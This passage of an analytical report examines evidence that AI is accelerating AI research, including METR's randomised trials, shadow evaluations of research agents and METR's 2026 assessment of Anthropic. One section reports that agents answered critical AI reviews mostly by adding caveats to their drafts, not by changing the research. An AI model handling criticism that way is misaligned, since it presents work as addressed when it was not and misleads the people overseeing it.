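Including unreleased models can also make progress look faster. Globaia reports that METR's November 2026 figure for Anthropic was higher than the company's own, mainly because METR included newer models that the public could not use. A fair comparison must include unreleased models in both periods, dated by when the company finished them.

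The choice of tests also matters. Todd reports that Mythos Preview was well ahead of trend on Anthropic's version of the index, but outsiders estimated that it was on trend on Epoch's. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agentic tests. If so, it may be a better guide to research ability but a worse one to general progress.

### Why the 2024 speed-up is not evidence of self-improvement

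Reasoning models gave companies new ways to improve results, by using more computing power for reinforcement learning or to let the finished model work longer on each question. Epoch notes that these changes came within a few months of each other, so it can't separate their effects. It also notes that the speed-up is clearest in mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning is easiest to use.

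A company can scale up a new training method very fast while the method is still cheap. Suppose it spends 99 units of compute on ordinary training and 1 on reinforcement learning. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total from 100 to only 109. A second tenfold increase raises it to 199, and a third to 1,099. The first two increases might produce large gains for little money, but the third costs several times as much as everything before it.

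The timing also counts against self-improvement as the cause. Popst, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that growth in the ECI sped up at least 18 months before AI coding tools gave researchers much help. He doubts that the tools sped up anyone at an AI laboratory before models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex, which came out in September 2025. This is his impression rather than a measurement, and earlier models already helped in smaller ways, such as by scoring other models' answers. But such help seems unlikely to have nearly doubled the pace of progress in 2024.

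Popst thinks the speed-up may be temporary, because companies were expanding expensive methods from a low base. *METR Time Horizons* makes a similar argument and predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute. Two years at the faster pace would still make models' time horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been.

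The predicted slowdown had not appeared on the ECI by September 2026. Reinforcement learning may have had more room to improve models than predicted. Or its gains may already have been shrinking while help from AI made up the difference, in which case AI was contributing more to its own improvement even though the ECI kept rising at a steady rate. The public record isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

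## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

An index such as the ECI scores finished models, so it can't show how much of the development work AI did. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes this point about public benchmarks in general and uses evidence from inside the company instead. The quantity to measure is research uplift, or how many times more research gets done with AI help than without it. Uplift is hard to measure because a team can't do the same month's work twice, once with AI and once without.

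Companies mostly publish counts of activity, which are the weakest evidence of how much AI speeds up AI research. Surveys, workplace records, controlled trials and tests of AI working alone each come somewhat closer to measuring that speedup.

### Counts of activity

Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May. A post circulating at the time misstated this as 80% of Anthropic's engineers having "moved to agents". State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) corrected the post, because the figure is a share of code, not of engineers.

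Claude's share of the code doesn't show how much more work gets done either. If a team of engineers used to write 1,000 lines a day, an 80% share could mean that they still do and Claude adds 4,000, which makes output five times as large, or that Claude now writes 800 of the same 1,000 lines, which leaves output unchanged. Anthropic also reports, in a figure cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that merged lines per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. This helps a little, but AI may use more lines for the same job, and some of the new code may do things that nobody would have bothered to build by hand.

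In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimated share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so outsiders have to trust Claude's judgement as well as the company's categories.

An index with a cut-off can also jump when the underlying change is gradual. Suppose "leading" a task meant doing at least 70% of its steps, and Claude did 60% of the steps in each task of a certain kind in February and 75% in August. The share of those tasks counted as led by Claude would rise from 0% to 100%.

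OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference (running AI models that write code for its staff) had grown a hundredfold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so this one must have started at 1% or less, but it could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that spending on AI coding help is still small compared with spending on staff and experiments.

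OpenAI's figure is better evidence than a count of lines of code, because the company could have used those chips for experiments and evidently thought the coding help was worth more. But the figure measures only how much computing power OpenAI devotes to AI help, not how much that help speeds up its research.

### What researchers report

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, including engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. It asked three questions about how much AI increased the value of their work, such as how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The median answer for how much faster they did their tasks with AI was 3 times.

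AI can increase researchers' speed more than the value of their work, because they choose different tasks when AI makes those tasks faster. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week. She spends 4 of them using AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken her 40 hours by hand, and the other 36 working without AI. The week's tasks would have taken 76 hours by hand, so she is 1.9 times as fast. But if the dashboard is only worth as much to her project as 6 hours of her ordinary work, the value of her week has risen by 5%.

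METR gives several reasons to doubt even the answers about value:

- Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been likelier to do so.
- METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. They may have been more cautious because they knew about METR's earlier finding that developers misjudge their gains.
- Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions. METR could see public results of the work in two of these cases, and was confident that both people had overstated the gain.

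Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, which covers the model's abilities and risks, reported a roughly fourfold productivity gain. METR mentions that the card included a Slack poll of 130 people. Staff were more cautious about whether the model could replace a person. Only 4 of 18 thought it could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it.

Anthropic doesn't appear to treat the fourfold figure as a measure of its research pace. In August 2026, the company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). This is also a self-assessment, but it covers the whole research effort, while individual researchers mostly see their own tasks.

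### What happens to the extra code

Workplace records show what people did without relying on their memory or enthusiasm. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company through what the paper's subtitle calls a "2x mandate". Developers there submit each proposed code change as a pull request, which a colleague would normally review. AI came to write about 90% of these requests, and their number grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold.

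The company kept up with the growing number of requests by having people review a smaller share of them. That share fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 100 requests in early 2025, there were later 310, so the number without human review rose about ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

Some of the growth in output may therefore have come from lighter checking. Requests written by AI were as likely to be accepted as others, but they were longer and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance. If the unreviewed code contains more mistakes, people will later spend time on repairs that the count of requests doesn't include.

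The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review also became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code.

Even with thorough review, more code may not lead to more finished software. Suppose AI lets a team make three times as many changes to its code, but the team releases only 1.3 times as many versions and gains no users. Its output would appear to triple if measured by code changes, although users got little extra.

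There could be a similar gap behind Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged lines of code, but software releases are an imperfect measure of AI research. A small change to a training program can be very valuable even if nobody outside the company downloads it. It is also hard to use workplace records to separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes that happened at the same time.

### Randomised trials

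A randomised trial deals with that problem by letting chance decide who uses AI and when. METR ran the best-known one between February and June 2025. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes how it worked:

1. Sixteen experienced developers chose tasks of up to two hours or so from their own to-do lists on major open-source projects. They completed 246 in all.
2. They estimated how long each task would take, before they knew whether they could use AI for it.
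3. METR randomly allowed AI for some tasks and forbade it for the others.
4. The developers did the work, recorded their screens and reported their times.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

The result holds up well against the obvious objections. The developers often underestimated how long their tasks would take, but they made these estimates before the random assignment, so the errors should have affected both groups equally. Only 13 tasks were left unfinished, split evenly between the groups, and the lengths of the screen recordings were similar to the reported times. However, the study had only 16 developers, and METR's confidence interval for the increase in completion time ran from 2% to 39%.

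The slowdown result is now out of date, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. But their misjudgement is still a good reason to distrust self-reported gains. They had just done the work, and their estimates of how AI had affected their speed were off by about 40 percentage points.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. It published the results in February 2026 but called them an unreliable signal (METR 2026). The last column converts METR's changes in task time into speeds.

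| Developers | Change in time with AI | METR's interval | Speed compared with working without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84 times |
| The ten who returned | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22 times |
| The 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04 times |

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates a 6% speed-up across the whole sample, with a range of 5% to 25% depending on the context.

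METR thinks the true gains were probably larger than it measured, because some developers found AI too useful to give up. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their work without it, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

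Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can greatly change the measured speed-up. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 2 hours each by hand and 10% less with AI, and two tasks that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 with AI. All ten would take 56 hours by hand and 18.4 with AI, so she works three times as fast with AI. If she keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, METR measures a speed-up of only 1.1 times. But she might never have done those two tasks without AI, and they might not be worth 40 hours of her time. The threefold figure could then overstate the value of AI by as much as the trial understates it.

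The developers in METR's trial were maintaining open-source software, which is only part of what AI researchers do. Such trials will probably get harder to run as AI improves, since fewer people will agree to work without it. METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with better pay.

### Can AI do the research alone?

If AI could carry out whole research projects, it could act as an additional researcher as well as help existing ones. AI systems have written papers that passed blind peer review, but this is weak evidence that AI can do this. A company can submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that were accepted, and reviewers often disagree. When NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, had two committees judge the same papers, they reached different decisions on about a quarter of them.

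Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried a harder test that they call a "shadow evaluation". They gave an AI agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked researchers who had worked on the paper to grade the result. The agent couldn't look up the answer because it wasn't online yet, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

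They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble the data it learned from. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had:

- six days, including a one-day extension;
- $3,000 to spend on running Claude, and a separate allowance of chips for experiments;
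- a computer of its own with full access to the web;
- AI reviewers that could criticise its drafts.

The agents did nearly all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the research team, because nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about it beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

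The research was much worse. The graders gave one paper 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the other 1 out of 6 ("Strong Reject"). The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the original authors', but dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. Neither agent spent half of its $3,000. Their own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text when they should have changed the research.

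Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw almost all the same failures. But two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the work and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Stronger models have since come out.

Agents do far better when a program can score each attempt. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment on automated alignment research by Wen and colleagues (2026), in which agents looked for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker one's supervision. This problem matters because people may one day have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. In a limited comparison, the agents improved on human researchers' results.

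These results are compatible, because the agents in Wen and colleagues' experiment could keep trying until their score went up, while the agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide what would count as an answer. Predicting uplift therefore requires knowing how much of frontier AI research has such a score, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. AI judgement may also be improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Mythos Preview beat human researchers at making research decisions 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

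#### The point at which people become better value

Even when an agent's work can be scored, the agent might cost more than the people it replaces. METR (2026) proposed a measure that accounts for cost, called the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which people and the agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than people only below that budget.

METR tried to measure this speedup on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It started from the March 2026 record of about 86 seconds. METR interviewed two leading contributors and estimated that each further 1% gain in speed takes people about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500.

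Suppose an agent achieves a total gain of 0.8% after spending $1,000, 1% after $2,500 and 1.1% after $5,000. People would gain 0.4%, 1% and 2% for the same amounts. The agent's expenditure horizon is $2,500, where the two gains are equal. Running the agent again won't necessarily help. METR compares research to picking apples. If the agent can reach only the low branches, there will be no apples left for a second agent to pick.

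METR ran six long attempts with five models and estimated horizons between $0 and $3,000. The apparent progress by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 was random variation in training times and disappeared when METR checked again. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains, but at $2,500 for each 1%, an agent with a horizon of $3,000 matches people only up to a gain of about 1.2%. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* compares these horizons with an estimated $250,000 of human effort on the contest, and notes that METR did not test newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

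METR's set-up probably wasted money on unnecessary experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most attempts. METR thinks a cheaper set-up would hardly change the horizons because the agents ran out of good ideas. A larger limitation is that the agents worked alone. Laboratories mostly use AI in their research with a person directing the agent, and the two together may do better than either could separately.

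### From faster tasks to faster progress

If AI makes some tasks four times faster, research as a whole speeds up by less, because every job includes tasks that AI doesn't speed up. Suppose 70% of the work goes four times faster and the other 30% takes as long as before. A hundred hours of work then takes 17.5 plus 30 hours, or 47.5 in total, so the whole job goes 2.1 times faster. If AI sped up less than two-thirds of the work by the same factor, the whole job would go less than twice as fast.

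Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is the speed-up on that share, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share goes 2 times faster | 4 times faster | 10 times faster | Takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 70% | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 10 |

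Most of the benefit comes from increasing the share of work that AI speeds up. Making 70% of the work four times as fast saves more time than making 40% of it infinitely fast. The same formula applies to Anthropic's index. If the 26% of research that Claude leads used to take 26% of the staff's time and now takes none, the staff work about 1.35 times as fast. Any help Claude gives with the other 74% adds to this speed-up.

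The gain shrinks again because a laboratory also needs chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If a company spends efficiently, each input's share of the cost roughly equals its elasticity, so 1% more work from the staff adds about 0.33% to total research effort. If the staff do 2.1 times as much work with the same number of chips, total research effort rises to 1.3 times its previous level.

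Some AI progress doesn't come from research. Suppose algorithmic efficiency normally triples every year and training compute grows 4.5-fold. A 1.3-fold rise in research effort speeds up only the efficiency growth, so the combined growth rate increases by about 12%.

| Stage | What the calculation assumes | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI helps with | Four times faster | 4 times |
| All the work of the research staff | These tasks are 70% of the work | 2.1 times |
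| The laboratory's research effort | Staff have an elasticity of one-third, and the number of chips is fixed | 1.3 times |
| Overall AI progress | Better algorithms supply about 42% of normal progress | 1.12 times |

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real laboratory. With an elasticity of two-thirds instead of one-third, research effort rises 1.6-fold and overall progress speeds up by 27%. AI could add to the gain by helping researchers choose better experiments and waste fewer chips. The gain is smaller if a shortage of chips holds up most projects.

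The ECI can't settle the question because a 12% speed-up would add less than two points a year to its usual gain of 14, too little to notice given the variation in individual models' scores.

### What laboratories could publish

A laboratory could collect most of the missing numbers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen measures and assesses how feasible and how sensitive each would be. The table gives six that bear on uplift or on whether people can still check the work. Cunningham and colleagues point out the difficulty with prices.

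| Measure | What it could show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers divide their time | Whether they have moved from doing research to directing and checking AI | Tracking software invades privacy, and time spent isn't output. |
| How the company divides its compute | How much it relies on AI to do research | Someone has to classify every use. |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing staff | Chip prices fall while wages don't, which also changes the share. |
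| Trials of people, AI, and both together | How much people still add | Trials are expensive, and the results depend on the tasks. |
| Defects in AI-made work, by level of human review | Whether checking keeps up with output | Companies may define defects differently and be reluctant to publish them. |
| Yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency | Whether research is producing more | The figure doesn't separate AI's contribution from other causes. |

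No single measure is enough. If researchers spend less time on coding, for example, AI may be doing it, or the company may have changed its priorities. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the measures together. They also suggest that companies share the most sensitive ones only with auditors or governments, or publish them as averages for the whole industry.

Some of Cunningham and colleagues' requests would fill gaps in the calculation above. One of the easiest is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, and both. If they said that doubling the number of researchers would bring 20% more progress, the elasticity would be about 0.26, a little below the one-third assumed above. Their answers would still be opinions, but METR also recommends asking managers because they are closer to decisions about whether AI tools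 are worth the money.

Cunningham and colleagues also want a trial that measures how much more researchers achieve when they get a better model. The strength of the research loop depends on that gain, but most existing studies compare AI with no AI. A laboratory could give its newest model to randomly chosen teams a month before the others. This would avoid METR's recruitment problem, because nobody would have to work without AI. If the teams with the new model were no more productive than those with the old one, the loop would be weak, however much both groups gained from AI.

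Anthropic and OpenAI have started to publish figures of this kind. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic has reported on its staff's productivity, AI's role in development, and how well people can oversee its agents and intervene. OpenAI has reported how fast its experiments go and how often its coding agents succeed or need help on tasks of different lengths. Neither company has proposed a threshold for any of these measures at which it would limit the automation.

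## The independent assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026

Much of the best evidence about research uplift stays inside the companies, but Anthropic let METR see a large part of its own. METR's staff worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their report on 5 November. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speedup.

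Most of the findings below appear in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report's opening. The 80% figure comes from Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

| Question | METR's answer | How sure METR was |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are Anthropic's benchmark scores rising? | 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 | 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
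| How fast are its models improving on well-specified tasks overall? | About twice as fast | 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise METR |
| Did faster growth in training compute cause this? | No | Confident |
| How much of the current speed-up is due to AI? | Most of it, perhaps 80% | Very uncertain |
| Does AI mainly help people or work alone? | It mainly helps people | Anthropic told METR so, and METR saw signs that AI working alone would soon matter more |
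| Will anything block further progress in the next 12 months? | METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck | Not confident, because its view changed several times |

### What METR could see

METR's list of the data is long. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a summary of it, which includes:

- the scores of unreleased models on Anthropic's internal tests, with sample tasks and the amounts that AI agents spent on them;
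- the history of algorithmic efficiency in reinforcement learning and in pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text and other data;
- training compute in many separate areas;
- the number of staff, and which of them were responsible for which improvements;
- internal surveys, counts of code, and spending on AI agents over time;
- about 15 interviews with key staff.

Two Anthropic researchers met METR often, collected data for it and did some of the analysis. METR believed that nobody at the company knew more than these two about measuring the speed-up. The researchers' help made the assessment possible, but their mistakes or blind spots could have affected METR's conclusions. In a few cases Anthropic decided that information was too sensitive to share even with METR.

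METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, though companies including Anthropic and OpenAI give it access to their models and credit for using them. Its staff also hadn't expected this result. They reasoned that research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing compute, so a clear acceleration would require some other input to grow remarkably fast. Their change of mind makes the finding somewhat more convincing than if they had expected it. However, METR reported that the team still disagreed, and gave the doubling as the view of most of those who worked on the project.

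### Anthropic's version of the index

The 1.9 in the table was measured on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Like Epoch's index, AECI places models and tests on a common scale. According to hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal to Anthropic. The company combines these with Epoch's public data, but the two sets overlap too little to compare AECI scores directly with public ones.

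To check for acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores over time and divides the later line's slope by the earlier one's. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, the ratio is 1.9. METR expresses the acceleration in terms of time. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote it as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025.

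A single unusual model, such as Mythos Preview, can raise this ratio. Anthropic had estimated that its models, through Claude Opus 4.6, improved by about 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, equal to about five months of progress at that rate. Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model released later, scored only about 1 point above the trend, but it didn't directly affect Anthropic's ratio because it did not set a new record.

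If the year after October 2025 had consisted of ordinary progress plus one jump the size of Mythos Preview's, the index would have risen by 19.4 points. That is 1.4 times the old rate of 13.6 points a year, and close to the bottom of METR's interval. A ratio of 1.9 requires almost 26 points, so the jump could account for nearly half of the measured speed-up. Later models have to account for the rest. This check is rough because Anthropic fitted the old rate over a slightly different period from METR's baseline.

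The 95% interval covers uncertainty about growth on the index. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is a judgement about how fast the models are really improving, and it is wider because the index may measure that improvement poorly.

### What could make the estimate too high or too low

METR thought it might have overestimated the acceleration because AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Chan and Huamani describe these as tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and contrast them with "messy" ones. Scores on gradable tasks could rise quickly while research judgement, where Kirgis and colleagues' agents were weak, hardly improved. METR limited its main conclusion to well-specified tasks and said it was less sure about others.

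The baseline may also be too low. METR said there were reasons why Anthropic's early growth, from 2023 to 2025, might have been unusually slow. If the company's normal pace was 20% faster than the measured baseline, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.6, and the bottom of the interval falls from 1.5 to 1.25. Some of the acceleration would then be a return to normal after a slow period.

METR also gave reasons why the estimate might be too low. Some of the growth rates it saw had risen further in recent months, which an average over a year would partly hide. Growth on AECI had also sometimes understated growth in models' real-world capabilities. Finally, progress could speed up again if AI takes over more research tasks, though this is a forecast and not evidence of what had happened by October 2026.

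### Where the 80% comes from

Infobae reports the 80% figure without a calculation and adds that METR considered it very uncertain. METR's summary refers only to "a majority". Chan and Huamani report that the researchers described their estimate of AI's role as a guess. The figure is best read as a judgement by people who had seen a lot of confidential data.

The published findings support that judgement mostly by elimination. Scores rose faster without faster growth in training compute, so something else must have changed. Anthropic's staff were using AI heavily and said it helped them a lot. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR thought AI's contribution had been growing.

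An argument by elimination can fail if it overlooks an alternative. Anthropic may have hired more researchers, run more experiments, found better methods of reinforcement learning, collected more useful data or learned from its rivals. METR had figures for several of these, including the number of staff, but outsiders can't see how it weighed them. Anthropic also uses chips for more than training. Its combined spending on compute for training, research and internal use rose about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Some of that paid for the AI assistants whose effect METR was trying to measure, and some presumably paid for experiments that would have helped even without the assistants.

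METR warned that it might have given too little weight to causes other than AI. It thought such causes had probably played a large role in late 2025, when the faster growth began. The acceleration may therefore have started mainly because of other causes and continued because of AI. The 80% figure describes October 2026 and shouldn't be applied to all of Anthropic's gains over the year.

The 80% is a share of the acceleration, not of total progress. If the pace of progress has doubled, AI accounts for 80 percentage points of the 100% increase, and without its contribution progress would still be 1.2 times its old rate. The table gives the pace without AI's contribution for METR's full range and for a lower share.

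| Overall speed-up | Pace without AI's contribution, if AI caused half of the speed-up | If AI caused 80% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.15 times | 1.06 times |
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 times | 2 times | 1.4 times |

In the middle row, if AI caused half of the speed-up, it makes progress 1.33 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If AI caused 80% of the speed-up, progress is 1.67 times as fast. Both effects would be large, but smaller than the headline doubling.

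Doubling the pace without faster growth in training compute would also require much faster improvement in everything else. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration of uplift, that algorithmic efficiency normally triples every year and training compute grows 4.5-fold. If the index follows their combined growth, and compute keeps growing as before, efficiency would have to rise about 40-fold a year to double the pace. That is hard to believe for AI in general, but easier to believe for tasks that a program can grade, where reinforcement learning and better-targeted data can raise scores quickly. The words "well-specified tasks" are therefore an important part of METR's conclusion, although newspaper accounts of a company moving "twice as quickly" tend to omit them.

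By the same figures, if AI supplied 80% of a doubling purely by making researchers more productive, they would have to get through about 12 times as much work with an elasticity of one-third, or 3.5 times as much with an elasticity of two-thirds.

### The reports of twelvefold productivity

Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model claimed, on average, to be about 12 times as productive with it, according to informal Slack polls and interviews described by The Indian Express. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that figure.

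The match between this figure and the calculation above is a coincidence. METR did not rely on the polls. According to Infobae, METR considered them very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and a gain for one person isn't a gain for the whole company. By Amdahl's law, someone who works 12 times as fast on 70% of a job finishes the whole job only 2.8 times as fast.

METR had objected to this kind of evidence before. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other things, it criticised the size of the staff survey, the coarseness of the questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR also knew from its own trial in early 2025 how badly both developers and experts can misjudge AI's effect. According to the trial's abstract, reprinted in Language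 Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, economists had predicted that AI would shorten the tasks by 39% and machine-learning experts had predicted 38%, but the tasks took 19% longer.

A more exact question might produce lower estimates. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* responded to the company's earlier claim of a fourfold gain by asking whether Anthropic would be just as happy to give up all AI help if every technical employee could instead do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood thought it very unlikely that AI was worth that much. A twelvefold gain in the same sense would mean doing an ordinary month's work in less than two working days.

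In July, Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR based another estimate on Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code. He argued that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models all imply that coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher could get done. Others at METR disagreed, and the assumption about quality is a large one. Even if Kwa is right, a gain of about that size made overall progress only 12% faster in the earlier illustration.

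METR fairly described the interviews and surveys as "consistent with" AI doubling the pace of progress, but they would also be consistent with a much smaller effect. The case for acceleration depends on the benchmark scores, while the claim that AI is the main cause depends on the compute data and on evidence Anthropic redacted.

### Why the public trend looked steady

Epoch's public index rose at a nearly constant rate until September 2026, which seems inconsistent with a doubling at one of the leading companies. Much of the difference comes from models the public could not use. According to The Indian Express, METR's data included three unreleased models, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October. None of them could have affected a public index before its release.

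Mowshowitz thinks the released models alone were still consistent with Mythos Preview being a single step up and the pace otherwise staying the same. He had doubted that explanation but considered it reasonable until METR added the internal models. Peter Wildeford, whom he quotes, guesses that companies run AI with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users, so outsiders may underestimate what even a public model can do inside a laboratory.

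An industry-wide index can also miss a change at one company. Suppose the best model scores 160 and the record rises by 15 points a year, while another company is at 150 and has been gaining 13 points a year. If that company speeds up to 25 points a year, it catches up after twelve months, at 175, and the public record still shows a straight line. The line bends upwards only in the second year. This can explain only part of the difference, because Anthropic's released models were already among the leaders by mid-2026.

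If AECI leans towards coding and agentic work, as Todd suspects, it will also rise faster than Epoch's index when a company concentrates on those skills.

Reasoning models are a less likely explanation because they arrived well inside METR's baseline period, although Epoch AI connected their arrival with the earlier speed-up on public measures. A later expansion of reinforcement learning could still explain why growth rose again after October 2025, especially on tasks that are easy to grade.

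If Anthropic's pace of progress has really doubled and the gain extends beyond its own tests, its next models should score clearly above Epoch's trend of 14 points a year. If they beat the trend only in coding and mathematics, the acceleration is narrower than METR's main figure suggests.

### Why Anthropic's own estimates were lower

Anthropic had published several lower estimates in the preceding months. It said in its August risk report that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace of its research. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to Mowshowitz. The system card for Haiku 5.5 later put it at 1.7 times, a figure that excluded the newer, unreleased models METR included.

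These estimates conflict less than they seem to. "At least 1.5" is compatible with 1.9, and 1.7 is inside METR's interval. On a trend of 13.6 points a year, the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is less than 3 points over twelve months. A year that went about twice as fast is also not the same as a lasting doubling. METR's interval for the year extends down to 1.5, and a few strong models at the end of the year aren't enough to show that the pace will hold.

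Newer data are only part of the explanation. METR also reviewed the August report, along with a private version and other confidential data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", meaning that it was too low even for August. A company that wanted to exaggerate its progress before selling shares would be unlikely to publish an understatement, though Anthropic may have had other reasons to be cautious, such as the commitments in its safety policy.

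### The redactions

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic could remove any information that wasn't already public. METR could then disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the removed information. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

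METR acknowledged that the redactions prevent outside readers from assessing the evidence, comparing it with other sources or reaching their own conclusions, so they have to trust METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. Full publication might not have settled the argument either. METR said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it all together.

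Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions on the day of publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check. But he argued that publishing exactly what drove the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks that worried METR.

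McCandlish's argument is a good reason to keep methods secret, because competitors would copy a training method if it doubled Anthropic's progress. The argument is weaker for totals, such as the growth in research staff or in compute for experiments. Those figures would help outsiders test the rival explanations, and competitors would learn little from them about how to train a model. McCandlish called the decision a trade-off that the company was still assessing. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its rate of progress in the coming weeks, including how it stood against its safety policy.

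Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but preferred this report to none, and he endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the rest. He was less surprised by the findings than by other people's surprise at them. He noted that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further than the report's main conclusions and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. Some well-informed people therefore took the result seriously, but nobody relying on the public version could check it independently.

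### OpenAI and Google

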